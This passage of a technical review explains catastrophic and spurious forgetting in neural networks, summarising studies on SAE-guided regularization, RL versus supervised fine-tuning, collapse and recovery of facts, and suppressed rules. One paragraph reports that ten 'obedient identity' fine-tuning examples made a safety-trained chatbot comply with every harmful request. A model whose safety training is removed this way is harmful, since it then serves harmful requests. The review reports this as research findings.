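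Si and Qin's penalty applied to every direction in activation space. Faber and colleagues' method, SAGA, uses an SAE to choose which directions to protect. At the end of each task, it fits a new SAE to the network's representations of stored images. For each image it then calculates the encoder's Jacobian $J(x)$, a matrix that shows how much each dictionary entry's strength would change if the activations changed slightly. Later training pays a penalty proportional to

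$$\big\|J_r(x)\,\delta(x)\big\|^2 ,$$

where $\delta(x)$ is how far the image's representation has moved and $J_r$ keeps only the $r$ directions to which the encoder is most sensitive.

For example, suppose only one dictionary entry is active on an image, and its strength is twice the first activation. Changing the first activation by 0.1 then adds $0.2^2 = 0.04$ to the penalty, and changing the second activation adds nothing. Another image may have different active entries and therefore different protected directions. SAGA discards the SAE after calculating these directions. It also replays stored images and keeps the anchors from every earlier task.

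Faber and colleagues tested SAGA on sequences of ten class-incremental tasks. The table shows final accuracy averaged over three runs. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

| Method | CIFAR-100, pretrained | CUB-200, pretrained | ImageNet-R, pretrained | CIFAR-100, from scratch | Tiny ImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 9.8% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 8.4% | 6.8% |
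| Replay | 45.6% | 64.2% | 52.9% | 18.3% | 25.1% |
| ER-ACE | 63.9% | 56.9% | 57.1% | 32.2% | 32.4% |
| DER++ | 57.2% | 68.9% | 58.4% | 36.3% | 29.9% |
| SAGA | 76.0% | 73.7% | 61.6% | 28.5% | 28.3% |

With pretrained networks, SAGA beat the best of the other methods by 12.2, 4.8 and 3.2 points. With networks trained from scratch, it did better than ordinary replay but worse than the best alternative. The two groups of networks also had different architectures and mostly different data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of pretraining.

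SAGA also seems to have made learning harder for the networks trained from scratch. A method's average peak accuracy across the ten tasks is roughly its final accuracy plus nine-tenths of its average forgetting, since the last task has had no chance to decline. On CIFAR-100 from scratch, this gives about 63% for SAGA and 83% for ordinary replay. With the pretrained network, it gives about 98% for both. A pretrained network may already have most of the features it needs, so restricting movement interferes less with its learning. This fits the trade-off that Si and Qin found between stability and learning.

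The SAE may contribute little to the gains. When Faber and colleagues replaced its directions with random ones and kept the rest of the method, accuracy on the three pretrained tests was 71.7%, 70.7% and 61.1%, still higher than every conventional method. Directions taken from the classifier's weights beat the SAE's on CIFAR-100 but did worse on the other two tests. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from holding stored representations in place.

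SAGA also uses more memory than its competitors. In most of the tests, every method had a replay buffer of 500 images, but SAGA saves another copy of the buffer after each task, along with its representations and protected directions. During the tenth task it can use nine such copies. Faber and colleagues don't claim to compare the methods at equal memory, so some of SAGA's lead may come from the extra stored data.

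### Protecting features in language models

Protecting individual weights has another drawback in language models, because each weight usually contributes to many features. *From Weights to Features* (Ning, Xue and colleagues, 2026) estimated that a typical neuron in the middle and later layers of Gemma 2 9B writes to between 500 and 1,350 of the SAE features in its layer. Protecting that neuron for one task therefore restricts features that another task may need to change.

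Their method measures change in the features of a frozen, pretrained SAE. For each feature $i$, $d_i$ is the average change in its strength, $p_i$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how much to preserve it, and $m_i$ is a score for how much the new task uses it. Training on the new task adds two penalties, each averaged over all the SAE's features:

$$\beta\,\big\langle p_i\,\max(0,\,d_i-\varepsilon_s)^2\big\rangle + \alpha\,\big\langle \max(0,\,\varepsilon_p m_i - d_i)^2\big\rangle .$$

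The first penalty applies once a protected feature has changed by more than $\varepsilon_s$. The second applies when a feature that the new task uses has changed too little, so the model can't avoid forgetting by learning nothing. EWC is the special case that tracks weights instead of features, penalizes any change and has no second penalty.

One version of the method stores no old data and protects the features that the new task doesn't use. The other stores the model's activations on 200 sequences from each old task and protects every feature on those sequences. Ning and colleagues tested both on TRACE, a sequence of eight varied tasks, and MedCL, a sequence of ten biomedical tasks. The table gives the average final score on all tasks, where 1 is perfect.

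| Method | Storage per task (Gemma) | TRACE, Gemma | MedCL, Gemma | TRACE, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | none | 0.379 | 0.482 | 0.556 |
| EWC | 6.5 GB | 0.524 | 0.477 | 0.564 |
| SAE penalty, no old data | 197 KB | 0.539 | 0.501 | 0.575 |
| SAE penalty, stored activations | 1.4 GB | 0.559 | 0.620 | 0.601 |
| O-LoRA (separate weights per task) | 0.45 GB | 0.627 | 0.509 | 0.602 |

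The version without old data beat EWC in every comparison, but its lead on TRACE with Gemma was within the variation between runs. Its clearest advantage is that it needs less storage. Keeping activations helped most on MedCL. O-LoRA, which adds weights for each task, did best on TRACE with Gemma. In a single run, removing the second penalty lowered the score from 0.538 to 0.480, and the model both learned and remembered less.

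In Gemma, EWC showed the same trade-off between retaining old tasks and learning new ones as in Si and Qin's image classifiers. With a penalty 100 times stronger than the one Ning and colleagues chose, Gemma retained 99% of its performance on each task, but its average score right after learning a task was 0.412, compared with 0.564 for plain fine-tuning. Ning and colleagues also measured how much protecting the neurons important to one task would restrict another task's SAE features. The restriction was 91% to 96% as strong as the restriction on the protected task's own features, compared with 43% to 61% when they protected SAE features directly.

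This supports the explanation, but the test favors SAEs because it defines what each task needs in terms of SAE features. It also measures the overlap between directions, not whether the restriction hindered learning. A more neutral test would train a model on one task with each kind of protection and measure how fast it learns the next.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Some training methods cause less forgetting even without a penalty or stored data. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two by training a 3-billion-parameter language model on math, science questions or the use of software tools. They repeated the training dozens of times with different settings and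 tested each resulting model on unrelated benchmarks. When both methods reached the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning had hardly reduced the model's old abilities, while supervised fine-tuning had reduced them substantially.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's answers less than supervised training does. Suppose a network is shown a handwritten even digit and any even digit counts as a correct answer. For an image of a 4, it gives "4" a probability of 0.5, "2" a probability of 0.1, and the odd digits 0.4 in total. Rewarding correct answers removes the odd digits and rescales "4" to 0.83 and "2" to 0.17. The KL divergence of these answers from the old ones is $\ln(1/0.6) \approx 0.51$, the smallest possible for a network that is always right. If the supplied label happens to be "2", supervised training pushes the network toward always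 answering "2", which has a divergence of $\ln(1/0.1) \approx 2.3$.

To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on that digit task and on pictures of clothing, then continued training it on the digits alone. The KL divergence between the old and new answers to the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Changes in the activations explained 52% to 55%, and changes in the weights 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

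This advantage does not require reinforcement learning. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the small network on supervised labels chosen to keep its answers as close as possible to the old ones, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Of the four training methods they compared on the science questions, the two that learned from the model's own answers caused less forgetting than the two that learned from supplied answers, whether or not the methods also penalized wrong answers.

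Later studies have found limits to both claims. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate link between KL divergence and forgetting on one dataset, but models with a larger divergence often forgot less on another. Each combination of model and dataset had only six data points.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that reinforcement learning can also cause substantial forgetting. They argue that earlier tests used old or narrow tasks, some of which the models may have seen in pretraining. They trained a model that reads images and text on five recent datasets in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. With the best standard reinforcement learning method, average accuracy fell from 70.1% right after learning each task to 55.9% at the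 end. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell further, from 62.8% to 40.3%.

Luo and colleagues object to measuring the KL divergence on the new task, because forgetting depends on how the answers to old tasks change. They prove that the drop in an old task's average score is at most

$$B\,\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D},$$

where $B$ is the range of possible scores, $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens, and $\bar D$ is the average divergence per token on the old task. This guarantee is weak for long answers. With 1,000 tokens, a divergence of just 0.002 per token already allows the score to fall by its full range.

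One method, similar to EWC, penalizes changes to the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks, on the theory that these tend to have high Fisher information. With this penalty, average accuracy fell only from 69.7% to 67.3%. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen parameters gave a final accuracy of 56.2%, so the benefit depended on which parameters were protected.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on science questions and identified the attention heads (the units that move information between positions in the text) responsible for its answers. They replaced heads' activations with those from an altered question and searched for a small set of heads, or circuit, whose replacement changed the answer. The original model's circuit contained 297 heads. After supervised fine-tuning,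 the new circuit included 52% of them, and after reinforcement learning it included 68%.

The original circuit makes up more than half of the model's 576 heads, so some overlap would occur by chance. A random set as large as the supervised model's circuit would include 46% of the original heads on average, and one as large as the reinforcement learning model's would include 51%. The overlap after supervised fine-tuning was only slightly above chance, so either the fine-tuning rearranged nearly the whole circuit or the search doesn't reliably find the same heads. Running the search twice on the original model would show which is more likely.

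The researchers applied reinforcement learning to the model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison shows the effect of adding reinforcement learning, not of using it instead. They found the circuits using chemistry questions, which belong to the new task, so the overlap doesn't show whether the heads behind the old abilities survived. The reinforcement learning model retained more of those abilities even though its answers on the old benchmarks had moved further from the original model's. Researchers could test whether preserving the circuits for the old abilities explains the difference by finding those circuits in two models trained from the same starting point, one with each method.

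## Why do language models lose facts during fine-tuning and then recover them?

A language model that can no longer answer a question after fine-tuning may still have the answer stored. According to Palit and colleagues, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan found in 2024 that a different prompt could restore abilities that a model seemed to have lost. In 2025, Zheng and colleagues named the phenomenon spurious forgetting. They define forgetting as spurious if further training on data that shares no facts with the old task restores the old performance.

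One of their examples starts with Llama 2 7B Chat, a safety-trained chatbot that refused every harmful request in a standard test. After fine-tuning on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity, it refused none. Fine-tuning on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then brought the refusal rate back to about 99%. By itself, this is weak evidence that the original safety training survived, because refusing is a simple behavior that ten examples might teach from scratch.

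### Retraining on other people's facts

Zheng and colleagues' main experiment rules out relearning. They invented 200,000 people, each with a name and six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer. They trained a language model from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 of these people, then on questions about them, and finally on questions about 20,000 new people, which didn't repeat any of the old facts. In the first 150 of the 62,500 training steps on the new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. It later rose to only about 20%.

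At each checkpoint, researchers retrained a copy of the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so the copy could answer the other half only from what the model had already stored. The retrained copies scored nearly 100% after 150 steps and 96% at the end, so almost all of the lost accuracy was recoverable.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the first steps of training on new people undo the model's "task alignment", its ability to apply stored knowledge to a task. Those steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the earlier training on questions, while later steps changed the bottom layers in almost perpendicular directions. The researchers therefore froze the bottom layers, which brought old-task accuracy to 44%. EWC reached only 13% and replay of model-generated examples 19%, at about the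 same accuracy on the new task. But 44% is less than half of what the retrained copies could answer, and replaying a fifth of the real old data reached 77%.

With six layers frozen, Llama 2 7B Chat complied with only 1% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on the ten identity examples, compared with almost 100% without freezing. But freezing can reduce performance when the new task requires new knowledge. In a sequence of edits to a model's factual knowledge, freezing six layers lowered the success rate from 62% to 51%, although freezing a single layer after the first set of edits raised it to 71%.

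Their account leaves it unclear why learning to answer the new questions should disrupt answers to the old ones, which had the same format. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found a similar collapse when they fine-tuned a model on facts about new invented people. The collapse came within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new people. The model's attention patterns, which determine how much weight it gives each part of the text, hardly changed. A toy network with one hidden layer and no attention reproduced the main results, so they traced the problem to the way the network stores associations between names and attributes.

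### Collapse, recovery and erosion

Palit and colleagues studied a version of this collapse that reverses without any retraining on old data. It is the case from the section on layers, in which fine-tuning a transformer disrupted old facts unrelated to the new ones. They pretrained the model on two sets, A and B, each describing 2,000 invented people. For each attribute, they gave half of the possible answers to A and the other half to B, so that A's hometowns, for instance, never appeared in B. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half.

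Recall of A's facts fell to 12% within about 50 steps, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then declined slowly. In a version of the model with feed-forward blocks, recall of A fell from near 100% to 53%, rose to 93%, and then fell to 75%. The sudden drop resembles the stability gap, but recovery from that gap usually relies on replay, and here the model never trained on A again. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly with no collapse.

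### A model with three ingredients

To explain this, Palit and colleagues built a small network that stores facts as pairs of keys and answers. The key represents the question, including the person's name. Each key is a vector with a part common to all facts and a part of its own,

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i .$$

Here $\mu$ is the common direction, $e_i$ is a random direction for fact $i$, and both have length 1. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the keys overlap. Keys for real questions overlap in the same way, because questions about hometowns use similar wording.

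The network multiplies the key by a weight matrix $W_1$ to get a representation $h_i$, rescales $h_i$ to a fixed length, and applies a readout $W_2$ that scores every possible answer:

$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_2\,\sqrt d\,\frac{h_i}{\|h_i\|}\right), \qquad h_i = W_1 k_i .$$

Here $d$ is the number of activations, and the rescaling is a simple form of the normalization that transformers apply before their readout. Palit and colleagues used 128 activations, 32 possible answers split into two halves, and 128 facts each for A, B and the new set, with $\alpha$ set to 0.5. The new answers again came from B's half. Overlapping keys, new answers concentrated in one half, and normalization were enough to reproduce the collapse, the recovery and the slow erosion.

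### Why the old facts move together

By the rule from the opening section, a training step on one input shifts the response to another in proportion to the dot product of the two. Summed over $n$ new facts, one step of size $\eta$ moves the representation of an old fact $a$ by

$$\Delta h_a = -\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_b (k_b\cdot k_a)\,\delta_b \;\approx\; -\eta\,\alpha\,\bar\delta ,$$

where $\delta_b$ is the error signal at new fact $b$'s representation and $\bar\delta$ is the average error signal. The approximation works because random directions in a large space are nearly at right angles. With the values above, the dot product of any new key with any old one is about 0.5, give or take 0.08, and nearly all of it comes from the common direction. Every old representation therefore moves by almost the same vector.

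The average error is large at first because every new fact pushes probability toward the same half of the answers. Pretraining covered both halves, so the network initially spreads its guesses about the new people over both, but the correct answers are all in one half. The correct answer within that half differs from fact to fact, so the pushes toward individual answers mostly cancel in the average.

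The network also learns what the new facts have in common much faster than it learns each individual fact, because the average error affects every representation with a weight of 0.5, while a new fact's own error affects its own representation with a weight of $1/n$, here 1/128. The network therefore moves every representation toward the new half of the answers long before it learns which answer goes with which person.

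### Why the shift hides facts without scrambling them

Suppose the model correctly gives Oslo as the hometown of someone in A. Its scores are 6 for Oslo and 3 for Rome, which are both in A's half of the answers, and 1 for Lima and 0 for Quito, which are in the new half. A common shift in the representations changes each city's score by the same amount for every person in A. If it adds 7 to Lima and Quito, the model answers Lima, with a score of 8. But Oslo still scores 3 points higher than Rome, and subtracting 7 from Lima and Quito restores the right answer.

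Normalization makes the collapse worse. If a representation has a component of length $s$ along the shift and a component of length $\sigma$ in its own direction, rescaling multiplies the second component by $\sigma/\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$. When $s$ is 1.1 times $\sigma$, the second component loses a third of its length, and two representations whose own components are unrelated have a cosine similarity of 0.55. Palit and colleagues measured close to these values when the collapse was worst, with a loss of about a third and an average cosine similarity of 0.54, up from 0.06.

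At that point, the small network recalled only 17% of A's facts, but for 93% of A's facts, the correct answer still had the highest score within A's half of the answers. For the transformer, the figures were 12% and 86%. The readout weights for A's answers changed by only about 5% during the collapse, because they receive a gradient only while the network gives those answers some probability for the new people.

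### Why normalization withdraws the shift

The same rescaling later brings the facts back. Suppose that all the new representations have the same length $s$ along the shift and the same length $\sigma$ in their own directions. Let $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ measure how much the shift direction favors the right answer over the network's current predictions, and let $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ be the same measure for a fact's own direction. After rescaling, the right answer's overall advantage is

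$$\gamma = \sqrt d\;\frac{s\,\gamma_{\text{sh}} + \sigma\,\gamma_{\text{ind}}}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}} .$$

Training changes $s$ in whichever direction raises this advantage. Differentiating with respect to $s$, and multiplying by $\alpha$ for the overlap between keys, gives the speed of the shift:

$$\dot s = \alpha\sqrt d\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\,\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}} .$$

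At the start, the network is confidently wrong about the new people, so $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is negative. Both terms in the bracket are positive, so $s$ grows. A longer shift helps by favoring the correct half of the answers and by outweighing each fact's own wrong guess. Once the guesses are in the correct half, the shift can't help choose among the answers in that half, and $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ falls close to zero.

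Then the network learns the individual facts. Each fact's direction now points to the right answer, so $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ becomes positive, and a long shift obscures correct information. The bracket turns negative and $s$ shrinks toward $\sigma\gamma_{\text{sh}}/\gamma_{\text{ind}}$. With $\sigma = 1$, $\gamma_{\text{sh}} = 0.1$ and $\gamma_{\text{ind}} = 2$, this limit is only 0.05. Since old and new representations move equally far along the shift, shrinking it for the new facts also shrinks it for the old ones.

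A fuller version of this equation, which doesn't assume that all the new representations have the same lengths, matched the measured shift to within 1% of its range. The theory also predicts that the end of the collapse depends on how well the network has learned the individual new facts, not on the number of training steps. When Palit and colleagues varied the transformer's learning rate and batch size, the lowest point moved from step 34 to step 100, but the model always recalled 36% to 44% of the new facts at that point. With only 125 new people, the lowest point came when the model recalled 89% of the new facts, so the timing can't be predicted from new-fact accuracy alone. In every condition, the shift in the small network peaked when $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ crossed zero.

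Removing any one ingredient from the small network changes the outcome:

| Change | Recall of A's facts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keys overlap less | The collapse slows down until only gradual forgetting remains | Updates for the new facts no longer move all the old representations together |
| New answers come from both halves | Gradual forgetting only | The representations still shift nearly as far, but the push toward one half is a tenth as strong |
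| No normalization, or a ReLU in its place | Collapse without recovery | The speed of the shift becomes $\alpha\gamma_{\text{sh}}$, which doesn't reverse when the facts are learned |

The result for answers from both halves fits poorly with Zheng and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy collapsed even though the answers for old and new people came from the same pools. Palit and colleagues suggest that a shift toward the new answers may be one concrete form of lost task alignment, but something else must have contributed to that collapse. One possible factor is that Zheng and colleagues' model learned to answer questions in a separate stage after pretraining, whereas Palit and colleagues pretrained theirs in a single stage.

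### Erosion

The recovery is never complete. Errors on the new facts are what reverse the shift, so this effect weakens as the network learns those facts. The readout also learns a bias toward the new answers, and nothing reverses that bias. Freezing the readout during fine-tuning raised the recovered accuracy in the small network from 56% to 61%.

The slow decline afterward comes instead from small random terms in the dot product of two keys, which push each old representation toward the answers of new facts with similar keys. These pushes differ from one old fact to the next, and no term in the equations reverses them. When the network got one of A's facts wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer of a random new fact. The network gradually loses B's facts too, partly because training on the new facts also refits the readout weights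 for their answers.

Preventing the collapse doesn't stop this erosion. Palit and colleagues blocked all weight updates along the common key direction throughout fine-tuning. The collapse disappeared, but after 5,000 steps recall of the old facts was 45%, compared with 51% without the intervention. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts raised the lowest recall of the facts that were never replayed from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%. A few old examples can counteract a shift that all facts share, but they do little about damage that is specific to each fact.

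### Subtracting the shift from a trained transformer

Palit and colleagues then tested whether the common shift causes the collapse in the transformer. For each fact $a$ in A, they split the change in its answer scores since the start of fine-tuning into two parts,

$$z_a(t) - z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t),$$

where $c(t)$ is the average change over all of A's facts about the same attribute and $v_a(t)$ is what remains. When they subtracted $c(t)$, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline was left. When they kept $c(t)$ and dropped $v_a(t)$, recall still collapsed and recovered, though less deeply. The shift brings many old facts close to losing, and the fact-specific changes push some of them over.

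They also restored groups of weights to their earlier values at the lowest point of the collapse. In the version without feed-forward blocks, restoring the weights that determine what attention writes removed 84% of the shift, while restoring those that determine which tokens attention reads from removed 11%. This agrees with Zucchet and colleagues' finding that attention patterns stay stable.

### Removing one direction in OLMo 2

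In a pretrained language model, the old questions are worded in too many different ways to average over. Acting on the weights may work instead, because the common shift in the small network comes from a single direction of the weight update. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and tracked 422 facts that it had mostly recalled beforehand. They compared new facts about invented people, who were randomly assigned employers, cities, citizenships and languages, with new facts about the manufacturers of real products that the model didn't know. In both sets, no new answer began with the same token as a tracked old answer.

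Recall of the old facts rose from 87% to about 93% before it fell. It rose because the model learned to produce an answer where it had previously continued the sentence in some other way. At several points, the researchers computed the change in each of 112 weight matrices since the start and removed its largest component (the top singular direction), which typically accounted for about 15% of the change's squared size. They tested the edited model, then restored the weights and continued training.

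| New facts | Training step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, after the edit | New facts, as trained | New facts, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

As a control, they removed a random component of the same size from each matrix, which left recall of the old facts unchanged. This is a weak test, because removing a random direction from a large matrix would rarely affect what the model computes. Removing the second-largest component of each update would be a stricter test.

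The edit also undoes part of the learning, so it might only return the model to an earlier stage of training. The researchers checked this by comparing models that recalled the same share of new facts. When both models recalled 34% of the new product facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the ordinary one 73%. The edit therefore does more than reverse training, but it isn't a practical repair, since it lowered recall on the invented people by 50 points at step 400.

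### Invented people and real products

With invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then declined again. With real products, recall never recovered, and it kept declining after the model had learned every new fact. The edit restored most of the recall, so the old facts were largely still in the model.

Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a name contains a clue to the answer. An invented name contains no clue to its owner's employer, so the shift only helps the model reach the right group of answers. A product's name does contain a clue, as when the name of a car model suggests its carmaker. The pattern shared by the new facts therefore keeps helping the model choose the answer, and $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ stays positive. In the earlier example, raising $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ from 0.1 to 1 moves the shift's resting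 point from 0.05 to 0.5, ten times as far from a full recovery. If this explanation is right, the regularities that help a model generalize to new facts also keep it from fully recovering the old ones.

The comparison doesn't isolate that cause. The invented people had four attributes with answers from a pool of 66, while the products had one attribute and 407 possible manufacturers. The model also learned the products much faster. Palit and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of facts differ in other ways and that they studied only one pretrained model. They describe their small network as deliberately extreme and expect recovery through normalization to be weaker on real data, although the collapse may be more general. A cleaner test would use the same products twice, once with their real manufacturers and once with the manufacturers shuffled.

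### Evidence from other pretrained models

A common shift does appear in other fine-tuned models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals on ordinary web text. The average difference in activations over the first few tokens was enough to reveal the fine-tuning topic. Adding that difference to a model's activations made it write about the topic, such as cake baking, in reply to unrelated requests. Removing the direction of the difference from three models made predictions of the fine-tuning data worse in all three and improved predictions of ordinary text in two. Mixing even one ordinary document into every ten fine-tuning documents greatly reduced the bias, much as spreading the new answers over both halves did in the small network.

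Overlap between old and new keys also seems to matter outside the toy model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on a mixture of facts it knew and facts it didn't. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Fine-tuning only on known facts caused no such decline. They then taught the model facts about invented places. When the names resembled real ones, forgetting grew sharply with the number of facts. Random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb42" caused almost no forgetting, even with a million facts. If the questions about both kinds of names had similar wording, the names must account for much of the harmful overlap.

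This experiment measured only how much the model forgot, so it doesn't show whether the facts eroded or the model temporarily lost access to them. A penalty on changes to the model's outputs, similar to LwF, cut the decline to about 2 points while the model learned the new facts almost as well. EWC and other penalties on the weights performed about the same as ordinary fine-tuning.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, found that forgetting depended more on the training examples for later facts than on those for the forgotten fact. They taught Qwen3 4B 20 invented facts, one after another. When training repeated each fact in the same two formats, the final model could answer 1% of questions about the earlier facts, compared with 46% when it saw 24 varied examples of each. In a separate test with one original fact and ten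 later ones, varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the original by about 38 points, while varied examples for the original made no clear difference. Repetitive data gives the updates more in common, so a larger common shift could explain this, but O'Neill and colleagues didn't measure one.

Some facts left traces even when the model could no longer use them. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact but kept a median of 69% of the increase in the probability of the sentence stating that fact. Some of the remaining increase may come from a general preference for sentences of that kind, which training on the other facts would also reinforce. Measuring the probability the model assigns to invented facts it has never seen would show how much.

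Spurious forgetting is less likely to fully explain lost facts when a model has little spare capacity. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model with spare capacity can nearly eliminate forgetting by replaying text it generates itself. Models pretrained close to saturation could not absorb new information without overwriting what they had learned.

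## How long does suppressed knowledge survive inside a language model?

A language model that stops using an ability during fine-tuning often still has it. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks such as counting a symbol in a string, then fine-tuned them on narrower versions of those tasks. Fine-tuning mostly added a thin "wrapper" on top of the old ability. Pruning a few weights or neurons could remove the wrapper, and a little training on the old data revived the ability.

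The old ability could still decay if fine-tuning went on for long enough. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, tested this by fine-tuning for up to ten million steps. (They are a different group from the Luo and colleagues who studied reinforcement learning.)

### A language with known rules

Luo, Lee and colleagues used an artificial language called the Random Hierarchy Model. Every sequence starts as one hidden symbol, which expands into two symbols. Each of those expands into two more, and the fourth expansion produces 16 visible tokens. Each level has 24 possible symbols. In the main experiment, every symbol has six interchangeable expansions, or synonyms, and the generator picks one at random. Each pair of symbols has at most one possible parent, so anyone who knows the rules can work out the hidden tree from the tokens.

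Each sequence requires 15 choices of rule, so there are $24 \times 6^{15}$, or about 11 trillion, possible sequences. The researchers trained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters to predict the next token, using 128 new sequences at each of a million steps. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (2024) argues that models discover such hidden symbols through correlations between tokens, and need more data for deeper levels. The transformer did learn the levels in order, starting with the rules closest to the tokens.

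For fine-tuning, the researchers kept three of each symbol's six rules and deleted the rest. That left about 344 million sequences, roughly one in 33,000 of the originals. The fine-tuning data contained no new rules and no examples of the deleted ones, but nothing in the loss specifically penalized the deleted rules.

### Using a rule and understanding it

To measure how often the model still used deleted rules, Luo, Lee and colleagues had it generate 8,192 sequences at each checkpoint and worked out the hidden tree behind each one. Before fine-tuning, about half of the rules the model chose at every level were ones the researchers would later delete.

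To measure the representation, they took a sequence made with kept rules and replaced one rule with a deleted synonym. This changes some of the tokens but not the symbol they stand for, so a model that understands the deleted rule should represent both versions alike when it predicts the last token. If $\hat h(x)$ and $\hat h(x')$ are the standardized activations for the two versions and $d$ is the number of activations, the similarity score is

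$$q = \frac{1}{d}\,\big\langle \hat h(x)\cdot\hat h(x')\big\rangle .$$

$q$ is close to 1 if the model treats the two versions as the same. For comparison, the researchers also replaced the symbol with a different one. If $q$ falls to its value in that comparison, the model represents a deleted synonym as if it stood for another symbol.

Another test measured the loss on the last token when deleted rules appeared only in the context. Every symbol directly above the last token used a kept rule, and all other symbols used deleted rules. A model can do well on this test without producing a deleted rule, just as people can understand words they no longer use.

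The researchers also fitted a linear probe to identify hidden symbols in sequences made with kept rules, then tested it on sequences made with deleted rules. Unlike the refitted probes in earlier sections, this one never trains on the material it has to recognize. It can therefore fail when the model still holds the information but encodes deleted rules in a new way. The score $q$ has the same limitation, although a rotation shared by all inputs would leave $q$ near 1 because it compares two inputs at the same checkpoint.

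### Fast suppression and slow loss

The share of deleted rules in the model's output fell from one half to near zero at every level, starting with the rules closest to the tokens and ending with the root. Meanwhile, $q$ stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps, at about the same time for all three levels the researchers tested.

The loss on sequences made entirely of deleted rules rose as soon as suppression began. When deleted rules appeared only in the context, the loss first fell, then stayed close to the best possible value, and rose only when $q$ started to decline. So for a long time the model could still use rules that it no longer produced.

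Prompting the model with deleted rules didn't make it produce them again. Given the first half of a sequence from the original language, it nearly always wrote the second half with kept rules, and the two halves usually fitted together, which required the model to identify the symbol behind the first half. Much later in fine-tuning, it often wrote second halves that didn't fit, almost always when the first half contained deleted rules. In pretrained language models, by contrast, a different prompt can sometimes restore a lost behavior.

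### Why deeper rules take longer to suppress

Luo, Lee and colleagues explained the speed of suppression by assuming that the model's features stay fixed and only its readout changes. Under this assumption, the first training step changes the scores in proportion to the difference between the new and old probabilities of the next token.

At level 1, a token has six possible partners before the deletions, each with a probability of about 1/6. Afterward, three of them have a probability of 1/3 and the other three have 0. Each probability changes by 1/6, so the squared changes add up to 1/6.

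At level $\ell$, the probability of a token is an average over $\ell$ choices of rule. If each symbol has $m$ rules, of which $k$ survive, there are about $m^\ell$ paths to a token before the deletions and $k^\ell$ afterward. An average over $n$ random paths has a variance of about $1/(vn)$, where $v$ is the number of symbols. The surviving paths also belong to the original set, so the two averages have a covariance of $1/(vm^\ell)$. The mean squared change is therefore

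$$\frac{1}{vk^\ell} + \frac{1}{vm^\ell} - \frac{2}{vm^\ell} = \frac{1}{v}\left(\frac{1}{k^\ell} - \frac{1}{m^\ell}\right).$$

When $k$ is much smaller than $m$, the signal is proportional to $k^{-\ell/2}$. If suppression time is inversely proportional to the signal, it grows as $k^{\ell/2}$. As predicted, the curves for the four levels lined up when the researchers divided the number of steps by $k^{\ell/2}$. The table shows the predictions when three of six rules survive, with level 1 set to 1. Learning the levels in pretraining takes far more data than suppressing them, probably because pretraining has to build the hidden symbols, while fine-tuning can reuse them.

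| Level | Data needed to learn it in pretraining | Suppression time, $k^{\ell/2}$ | Suppression time, full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 36 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 216 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1,296 | 5.2 | 3.8 |

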